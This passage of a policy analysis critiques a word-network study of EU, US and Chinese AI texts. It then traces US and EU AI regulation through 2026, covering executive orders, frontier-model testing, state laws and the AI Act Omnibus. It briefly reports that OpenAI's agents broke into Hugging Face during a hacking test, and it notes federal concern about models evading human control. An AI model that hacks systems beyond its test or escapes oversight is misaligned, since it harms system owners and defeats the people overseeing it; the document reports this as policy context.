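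The networks as a whole seemed to show the same pattern. In the EU network, "high risk" had the most links, and the most influential terms were "conformity assessment", "notified body" and "quality management", all parts of a procedure for approving products. In the US network, the most influential terms were the names of sectors, such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese network, they concerned generated content and its labelling.

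Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to tune, and China as social infrastructure to stabilise. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that international coordination fails because governments are not regulating the same thing, even when they sincerely want to coordinate. If Guo and Zhang are right, agreements like the Bletchley Declaration can achieve little.

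Readers can check the three headline results against the published counts. The last column uses the totals implied by the scores, including about 6,200 windows for China.

| Corpus and neighbour | Score | Windows with the neighbour | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* | Share of all windows that contain "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 (73%) | 22% |
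| US: robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 14% |
| US: harm | 0.182 | 657 | 147 (22%) | 14% |
| China: stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 (95%) | 37% |
| China: rights or interests | 0.225 | 75 | 75 (100%) | 37% |

The European result comes from a phrase repeated throughout the AI Act, whose first article lists a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights" among its aims. "Fundamental rights" shares 568 windows with "safety", not far behind "health", but ranks only eighth by score because it is also common elsewhere in the texts. Guo and Zhang infer from "health" that Europeans think of safety as the absence of physical injury, but this inference does not account for the rights in the same phrase. Their link to product law is still plausible, since the Act borrows its approval procedures from that law.

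The American result is much weaker, because the two nearest neighbours, "robustness" and "reliability", may each reflect a single use of the word. "Harm" is better supported, appearing with "safety" in 147 windows. It suggests that "safety" concerns protecting people at least as much as engineering performance.

One document, the White House science office's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (OSTP, 2022), also seems to dominate the American texts. The most frequent term listed for these texts is "automated system", with 209 uses. Biden's order uses the phrase only twice, but the Blueprint, subtitled *Making Automated Systems Work for the American People*, uses it throughout (text reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022). The Blueprint dates from October 2022, before the period that Guo and Zhang say they cover.

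By contrast, the American corpus can hardly contain the full order, which uses "AI" more than 300 times, because the whole corpus has 151 uses of "AI" and 69 of "AI system". If the Blueprint dominates, this would also explain why the word "right" has more links in the American network (0.367) than in the European one (0.306), the opposite of what the theory predicts. The sector names fit too, because the Blueprint repeatedly lists sensitive areas such as employment, education, health and criminal justice. "Finance", supposedly part of the core of American governance, occurs six times.

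In the Chinese texts, *anquan* appears in more than a third of all windows, so no neighbour can share its windows more than about 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. The score for "stability", 0.242, is close to the maximum the method allows for a word of its frequency, so comparing it with the American 0.383 means little. "Rights or interests" never appears without *anquan* nearby, and scores lower only because it is rarer.

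The meaning of "stability" is also uncertain. The 2023 measures require providers to offer "safe, stable and continuous" services so that customers can use them normally. Here "stable" means reliable. Guo and Zhang take "stability" to mean social order, as it does in many Chinese documents, but they would need to read the passages to know how often it has that meaning.

Guo and Zhang's window may be much wider than they intended. They chose 15 units to approximate one complex clause. But the AI Act alone has roughly 90,000 words, which should produce about as many windows, and the scores imply only about 7,400 for all the EU texts. This suggests that they had removed most words first, so 15 units could span well over a hundred words of the original, and two "neighbours" might be in different sentences.

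The differences that Guo and Zhang attribute to three institutional logics may simply reflect the kinds of document in the three collections, which include a statute, a set of principles for the public and rules on labelling. They also did not set a score at which any of their hypotheses would have failed. They acknowledge that policy texts may not match enforcement and that their data cover a single period. Because the data cover only one period, they cannot show whether ChatGPT changed anything.

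The legal instruments are better evidence than the networks, and they support part of the argument. China's measures depend on a service's public reach, while most of the AI Act depends on a system's intended use, so satisfying one regulator does not satisfy the other. But for frontier models, the American order and the EU's new chapter used nearly the same criteria, training compute and dangerous capabilities, and the British government proposed to do the same. "Incommensurability" is therefore too strong a word for the differences among the Western approaches.

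China's position is harder to classify. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and discussed deception and self-replication in a technical document, but no Chinese rule yet applied to a model because of its capabilities. The international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 included the EU and the United States but not China.

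## The United States, 2025–2026: From dominance to voluntary testing of advanced models

In January 2025 the United States was the only one of the four governments that could require frontier developers to report their safety tests. President Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. Over the next few months his officials removed the word "safety" from research agreements, a strategy and the name of an institute. In June 2026, after one model had proved unusually good at hacking, they asked, but did not require, developers to provide early access to their most capable models.

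### Taking out "safety"

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 leaves out "safety" and "risk", as well as discrimination, privacy and the effect of AI on workers, all of which Biden's order had covered. It keeps the word "bias" but applies it to a model's politics, calling for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). In the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, bias meant treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex.

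The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies buy and use AI. The new memo on use, M-25-21 of April 2025, replaced Biden's categories of "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI with a single one, "high-impact". Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, assess their effects and keep people able to intervene. A word count would pick up the loss of "safety" from the category's name but could easily miss that most of the duties stayed.

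Vice-President JD Vance made the change explicit at the Paris AI summit on 11 February, saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The speech was not binding, but it showed officials that talk of safety had fallen out of favour.

In March 2025 NIST, the standards agency that housed the American AI Safety Institute, sent the institute's partner scientists a new research agreement. According to Wired, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and asked them to give priority to reducing ideological bias. It also dropped a request for tools that trace the origin of content. Scientists could still study how models fail, but they had good reason to avoid calling that work "AI safety".

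On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February. CAISI kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, a role that Biden's national security memorandum had set out in October 2024. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and to resist what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

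### What the Action Plan kept

The administration published its main strategy, *Winning the Race* (the *2025 AI Action Plan*), on 23 July 2025. The first two of its three pillars, on innovation and infrastructure, run to roughly 6,000 words and contain "safety" only once, in the phrase "safety-critical". But the plan still includes much of what earlier plans had put under safety, under other headings.

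The clearest case is interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. The plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them harder to trick. The 2016 research plan had raised a similar problem and sought assurance before AI came into widespread use. In 2025 the stated reason for the research was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Its purpose had moved from restraining the use of AI to allowing more of it.

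The plan calls for NIST to publish guidance so that agencies can test AI systems themselves. It also proposes public test sites and at least two meetings a year where agencies and researchers would compare methods. It recommends that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, who would not have to submit models.

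CAISI would also study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In the 2016 research plan, "alignment" meant that a system's aims match those of people. Here it means agreement with a government's line, so counting the word across the two plans would combine two different meanings. CAISI followed through quickly, publishing an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that autumn, though this was not a regulatory action.

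The plan's biosecurity passage comes closest to a binding safeguard. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the plan calls for enforcement rather than reliance on voluntary assurances. Biden's order had also tied research money to screening. The danger is that someone will deliberately make a pathogen, so the passage fits the security framing, and it shows that the administration would accept compulsory rules against hostile actors.

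On most other subjects, the plan treats rules as the obstacle: "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It also called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake product reviews. If repeals count as follow-through, the administration kept this promise within five months.

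### The campaign against state laws

The Action Plan took a cautious approach to state AI laws. It recommended that agencies limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules, but that Washington not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, so the administration had little hope that Congress would quickly override them.

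Trump's order of 11 December 2025 dropped much of that caution. According to the text in the Federal Register, American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains", and state rules hinder that leadership. The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary was to list the most onerous ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money.

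*Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) describes the December framework as preempting, or overriding, most state AI rules. The order could not do that by itself, because a president cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

The White House therefore turned to Congress. In March 2026 it recommended a law that would stop states from regulating AI development and leave oversight to existing federal agencies, with no new regulator. It also proposed protections for children. The recommendations had produced no law by the end of September. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters then that the principles in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

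### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order in response. An early outline asked developers for 90 days of access to new models before public release (Defense One, 2026). Trump cancelled the signing in May, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). NOTUS attributes the cancellation to concerns raised by David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June.

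The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up testing in three steps. Officials first develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Finally, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose.

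Defense One and others described this period as the 30 days before public release. Under the order's text, it ends earlier, when the trusted partners get the model, so the government could have the model well over a month before the public does. The draft's 90 days and the order's 30 are therefore not quite comparable, though the cut is still large.

The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Its firm deadlines apply to agencies, which had 30 days for most of the work on defending government computers. The main legal threat to everyone else is its instruction that prosecutors prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break existing hacking and fraud laws.

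Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their own tests and covered biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking. Trump's order lets the government run the tests itself, but only with the developer's consent, and only cyber skills determine whether a model is covered. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency now lead the work, while NIST is only consulted and the order does not mention CAISI. The order is a clearer case of securitisation than its mild wording suggests, because an intelligence agency now decides which models are covered, using a test that the public cannot see.

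Both of Trump's orders are short enough to count by hand. The figures below exclude their titles, with rates per 10,000 words in brackets.

| Word | January 2025 order (about 620 words) | June 2026 order (about 1,170 words) |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 0 | 0 |
| risk | 0 | 1 (9) |
| dominance | 1 (16) | 1 (9) |
| innovation | 2 (32) | 5 (43) |
| security | 2 (32) | 11 (94) |
| cybersecurity | 0 | 8 (68) |
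| security or cybersecurity, outside official names and job titles | 1 (16) | 9 (77) |

The only use of "risk" is in "insider-risk", the danger that someone with access to a model will leak it. One occurrence in the January order equals 16 per 10,000, so most of these differences mean nothing. The last row is more informative because the gap remains after excluding the names of bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security, but most of the nine uses there come from the order's subject, cyber defence. The count shows that the security frame arrived and the competitiveness frame stayed, since the opening sentence still contains a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

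News coverage of the order was imprecise. NHPR's headline, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), used the word "safety", which does not appear in the order. Scientific American called the order a major shift from a laissez-faire approach, which seems right, but described Biden's safety efforts as voluntary too, although he had made some reporting mandatory. The administration presented the order as a continuation of its existing policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists it after the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Another White House fact sheet that month, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), covered a memorandum on military and intelligence uses and listed accountability and civil liberties alongside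 "American AI dominance".

Officials had until 1 August to design the testing framework. On 3 August a White House official said it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not tell what would happen if the NSA found a model dangerous and its developer wanted to release it anyway.

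### A new word and an accord

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. No outside attacker had directed them, so the June order's language about criminals and adversaries did not fit the incident.

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball reports that the controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and to keep it from hacking into other systems. The accord frames AI as a safety issue more plainly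 than any federal strategy since Trump's return.

The one-page accord is also a very weak instrument. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement, and the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps. The accord does allow that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump said he would never stifle the technology, and Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that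 only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Trump also signed an order that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The legal definition stays the same for now. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump had tested the name in a poll of his social media followers, 65 per cent of whom preferred it to "superior intelligence".

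The change in terminology complicates research on these texts. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas the accord uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Someone searching federal documents by keyword could therefore wrongly conclude that official interest in artificial intelligence collapsed after September 2026, or that officials suddenly came to believe superintelligence had arrived.

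In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report on three areas of risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Two of them, cybersecurity and biosecurity, were already in the Action Plan. The third, "model control and accountability", adds to the federal programme a danger described in Biden's order, that of a model evading human control. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). However, a task force cannot create a legal duty to report.

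### Did the core survive?

Writers at the Brookings Institution have argued that the core of federal AI policy has stayed the same across administrations. The documents offer considerable support for this view. Every federal research plan since 2016 has aimed at American leadership, and the Obama administration was already advising regulators to lower barriers to innovation. Congress has never passed a general AI law, so presidents of both parties have relied on voluntary standards and existing agencies. Trump's officials edited the NIST framework and renamed the AI Safety Institute instead of abolishing them. They also kept much of Biden's policy on DNA screening and on agencies' riskier uses of AI.

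The evidence on the other side concerns binding measures more than vocabulary. Trump ended the reporting duty for frontier developers. His administration dropped protection against discrimination as an aim of AI policy and tried to stop the states from legislating on AI, which Biden had not done. It also loosened some security rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.

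Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, takes a view between the two. Hendrix and Lennett quote her argument in *Science* that the administration's approach is "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". In her view, the government still intervenes heavily, but through trade restrictions, industrial policy, immigration controls and the overriding of state laws. The chip decisions fit her description well, as does Trump's July 2025 order on "woke" AI, which barred agencies from using models with ideological biases and so put a condition on companies that want federal contracts.

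Much of the disagreement over continuity is about what counts as the core of US policy. If the core is the wish to lead, continuity is easy to show but means little, because almost every government with an AI strategy wishes to lead. If the core is what federal law requires of frontier developers, policy changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. Over the whole decade, though, the duty Biden imposed on developers looks like the exception, since nothing comparable came before or after it. The Brookings case for continuity is strongest on research, standards and voluntary testing, and weak on civil rights and relations with the states.

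### Who regulated meanwhile

While Washington relied on consent, three states wrote binding rules for the largest developers.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
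| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it within days of Trump's order against state AI laws. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois will therefore soon be able to require the independent audits that companies accepted voluntarily when they signed the September accord.

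California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, so the federal definition remains in use although the federal duty has ended. Of the three, only SB 53 already counts as follow-through by the standard of binding rules that have taken effect, and it grew out of a state debate rather than a national strategy.

The FTC has been less predictable. A year after being told in the Action Plan to drop burdensome investigations, it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which it can use without an AI-specific law. A company that promised safeguards and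 failed to apply them could be liable, though the FTC has announced no such case against either developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to test frontier models or report the results. The June order's testing scheme and the September accord both depend on the companies' consent. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, six weeks after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

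## The European Union, 2025–2026: From trustworthy AI to competitiveness and sovereignty

At the start of 2025 the European Union had the kind of binding AI law that the United States lacked, although none of its duties applied yet. Over the next two years the European Commission kept the law but postponed its largest part. The problem it saw in European AI also changed, from a lack of public trust to lost growth and dependence on foreign technology.

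### Draghi's diagnosis

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* in September 2024 at the request of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. He argued that Europe's productivity had fallen behind America's mainly because Europe had missed the growth of internet companies, and that AI gave it a chance to catch up. He estimated that Europe needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year.

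The Commission's 2020 white paper had treated good rules as a way to increase demand for AI, but Draghi listed the rules among the obstacles. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that only large companies, often foreign ones, could afford to comply. He also cited the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, which some leading models had already passed.

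Draghi's report supports a case for simpler rules, but it is weak evidence that AI regulation was a main cause of Europe's slow growth. Its count of laws does not measure how much they slowed growth, and the AI Act cannot explain a gap with the United States that opened long before it. The report also blames scarce venture capital, high energy prices and a fragmented market.

### Three strategies in 2025

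The Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, a plan for its five-year term, on 29 January 2025. In her press statement, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2025), von der Leyen called it "basically the translation of the Draghi report". The Commission promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones. The Compass treats AI mainly as a source of growth, and dependence on foreign suppliers as a security problem.

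Two weeks later the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. A revised general law on defective products will still cover software sold after 9 December 2026.

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 concentrated on computing. It planned at least 13 "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with help for start-ups, and up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan presented the AI Act as a source of trust and legal certainty, and identified the burden on companies as uncertainty about how to comply. The same day, the Commission opened a consultation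 that included questions on simplifying the rules.

The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 directed about €1 billion to the use of AI in sectors such as health, energy and manufacturing. The Commission asked organisations to take an "AI first" approach, which means considering AI and weighing its risks whenever they make strategic decisions. It also encouraged public bodies to choose European and open-source products.

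| Document | Safety | Burden | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness Compass (Jan 2025) | No separate aim for AI | Paperwork across EU law | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| AI Continent Action Plan (Apr 2025) | A benefit of the AI Act that builds trust | Uncertainty about how to comply | Computing capacity in Europe |
| Apply AI Strategy (Oct 2025) | A risk to weigh when adopting AI | Obstacles to adoption | European suppliers, especially for public bodies |
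| Digital Omnibus on AI (Nov 2025) | A level of protection to preserve | Costs of complying without standards | Not mentioned |

### What the Omnibus proposed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be none. In September Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a single bill to amend several laws, proposed delaying those rules.

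The Commission's explanation of the proposal uses "burden" or "burdens" five times and "trustworthy" twice. "Safety" also appears twice, both times in the stock phrase about health, safety and fundamental rights, and "sovereignty" does not appear. These counts are small, and any text about simplification will mention burdens, but they do show that the Commission justified the delay by the cost of complying and did not use the sovereignty argument that ran through its other strategies.

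Companies can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Without standards, a company would have to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was, and pay for advice or risk a fine. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

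The Commission therefore wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. Once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, the rules would apply six months later to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and twelve months later to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Without that confirmation, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

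Several other changes had little to do with missing standards. The Commission proposed to:

- replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage it;
- stop requiring providers to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they judge harmless, for example because they do only preparatory tasks;
- extend the lighter treatment of small companies to somewhat larger ones;
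- let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias;
- put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems built on general-purpose models.

The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would save €297 million to €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of the extra annual investment Draghi wanted, so the Omnibus can have little direct effect on the growth problem he described. It helps companies more by giving them extra time.

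The European Commission published no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Within months, the Parliament and the Council of member states disproved that claim by finding alternatives to several of the proposals.

### How it ended

The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its members wanted fixed dates, for predictability, and a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes as easing compliance while keeping the Act's main provisions. The European Parliament (2026) approved it on 16 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the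 first high-risk rules would have started.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | From 2 Aug 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 Dec 2027 at the latest | From 2 Dec 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 Aug 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 Aug 2028 at the latest | From 2 Aug 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Companies support it, with no guaranteed level |
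| Registration of systems judged harmless | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content from systems already on sale | From 2 Aug 2026 | From Feb 2027 | From 2 Dec 2026 |
| AI sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 Dec 2026 |

Legislators moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated product.

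The delay allows more AI systems to stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, because the rules do not cover systems already on the market when they start, unless their design changes significantly. For example, the original Act would have covered a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027, but the new dates exempt it until such a change. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many providers change their software often, which will limit the effect, but the law gives providers a reason to release products before December 2027 and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

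In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made and spread sexualised images of real people. The EU's ban on such images followed within months and did not come from any strategy. It covers systems intended to make them and those that foreseeably produce them because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban as the ninth prohibited practice.

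### What applies in December 2026

The original eight prohibitions, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. The ninth has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI. Since August 2026 they have also had to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems and to mark AI-generated content, though companies with older systems had until 2 December to add the marks.

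The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. Its safety chapter lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make such codes generally valid but left the developers' legal duties in place.

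The EU therefore has stronger binding rules on frontier models than the other three governments, even though its 2025 strategies contain little about frontier risk. Legislators have also given the AI Office the power to inspect the premises of companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models, seal their records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

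The high-risk requirements on data, documentation and human oversight do not apply yet. Standards bodies published the first relevant harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and are still developing the rest.

### What sovereignty means in Brussels

The case for sovereignty starts from Europe's dependence on foreign technology. *The EU Digital Strategy between Sovereignty and Green Transformation* (Reiners and Kachelmann, 2025) cites estimates that foreign companies develop and make 80 per cent of the key technologies for Europe's digital transformation. Europe has 15 per cent of the world's capacity in the largest data centres, while the United States has 54 per cent.

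The Commission uses "sovereignty" for at least two aims. The first is to have more computing power on European territory. The gigafactories would provide this, but they would depend on chips that American companies design. The second is control, which a preference for European suppliers addresses. An American company that runs a data centre in Germany may still have to obey an American court order for its customers' data. Public spending can meet the first aim faster than the second.

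In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services for EU institutions. It scored suppliers on eight objectives, including their exposure to foreign law, the origin of their components and their openness to outside inspection. Officials could therefore assess degrees of sovereignty, and the standard applied only to suppliers that bid.

A binding rule would need legislation such as the promised Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission planned to propose it in 2026 in a "tech sovereignty" package with a revision of the Chips Act, the EU's law on semiconductor production. A proposal is not binding until the Parliament and the Council adopt it, so the sovereignty language has so far led to spending and purchasing criteria but not to new duties on AI companies.

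### Four narratives and the language of rivalry

Reiners and Kachelmann read EU strategy papers, laws and summit conclusions from 2015 to early 2025 and looked for "strategic narratives", the accounts that institutions use to make sense of a subject and justify their policies. They found four:

- a geopolitical narrative about digital sovereignty;
- an environmental one, in which digital and green change support each other;
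- a socio-political one about protecting fundamental rights;
- an economic one about growth and competitiveness.

Their study covers digital policy as a whole and shows that sovereignty was an established theme before the 2025 AI strategies. It also explains how the Commission can promote competitiveness without giving up the language of rights, since the four narratives have existed side by side for years. But the researchers interpreted the documents and did not count how often each narrative appeared, so the study cannot show whether one was displacing another. The documents also predate the Apply AI Strategy and the Omnibus.

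To measure change over time, researchers hand-coded the annual reports of the Commission's competition department from 2013 to 2023, distinguishing market arguments, such as benefits to consumers, from securitised ones, such as appeals to crisis, foreign rivals or strategic autonomy. Market arguments made up more than 80 per cent of the justifications at the start of the period, and securitised arguments more than 80 per cent at the end. The balance shifted in 2020, at first because of the pandemic, and talk of geopolitics and autonomy rose sharply in 2023.

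The reports are all of the same type, so they can be compared directly, but the coding scheme probably exaggerates the shift. It has five categories for securitised language and only two for market language. The most common of the five covers any link between competition and other policy aims, including aims unrelated to security, such as cutting emissions. The narrower categories on foreign rivals and autonomy are better evidence, and language in these categories became more common a year before Draghi's report. He seems to have given authority to an argument that officials were already making.

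### Retreat, repair or industrial policy

Critics see the Omnibus as a retreat. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called the wider package, which also covers data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The timing gives this view some support. The Commission refused a pause in July and proposed a delay four months later, after lobbying by European companies and tariff threats from President Donald Trump over digital rules. Several changes also matched what businesses wanted and were unrelated to the late standards.

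American pressure is harder to establish as a cause. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris on the day the Commission announced that it was dropping the liability proposal, but the Commission must have prepared that decision earlier. The Trump administration objected to the EU's rules on online platforms at least as strongly as to its AI rules, yet the Omnibus gave the Commission more power over AI on those platforms.

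The view of the Omnibus as a repair explains the delay best, because standards were missing on the original start date and all but one still are. It does not explain why the final law has fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready, or why the Omnibus proposed ending registration and companies' training duty. Legislators restored weaker versions of both.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes did too little to fix this. She calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delayed the requirements. She is right that most of the requirements will apply unchanged after the delay. Her criticism is hard to reconcile with the charge that the changes are a historic rollback, unless the delay becomes permanent.

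A third interpretation is that Europe has turned to industrial policy, and that sovereignty can justify rules as well as subsidies. When Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in August 2025, the Commission defended regulation as the EU's sovereign right. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by Philip Haynes of the University of Brighton, points out that the Omnibus delayed some duties while extending the restrictions on harmful uses. This interpretation fits the computing plans and the stronger AI Office, but it fits the Omnibus less well, because the Commission argued for that law on grounds of cost and legislators justified the new ban by citing harm to women and children.

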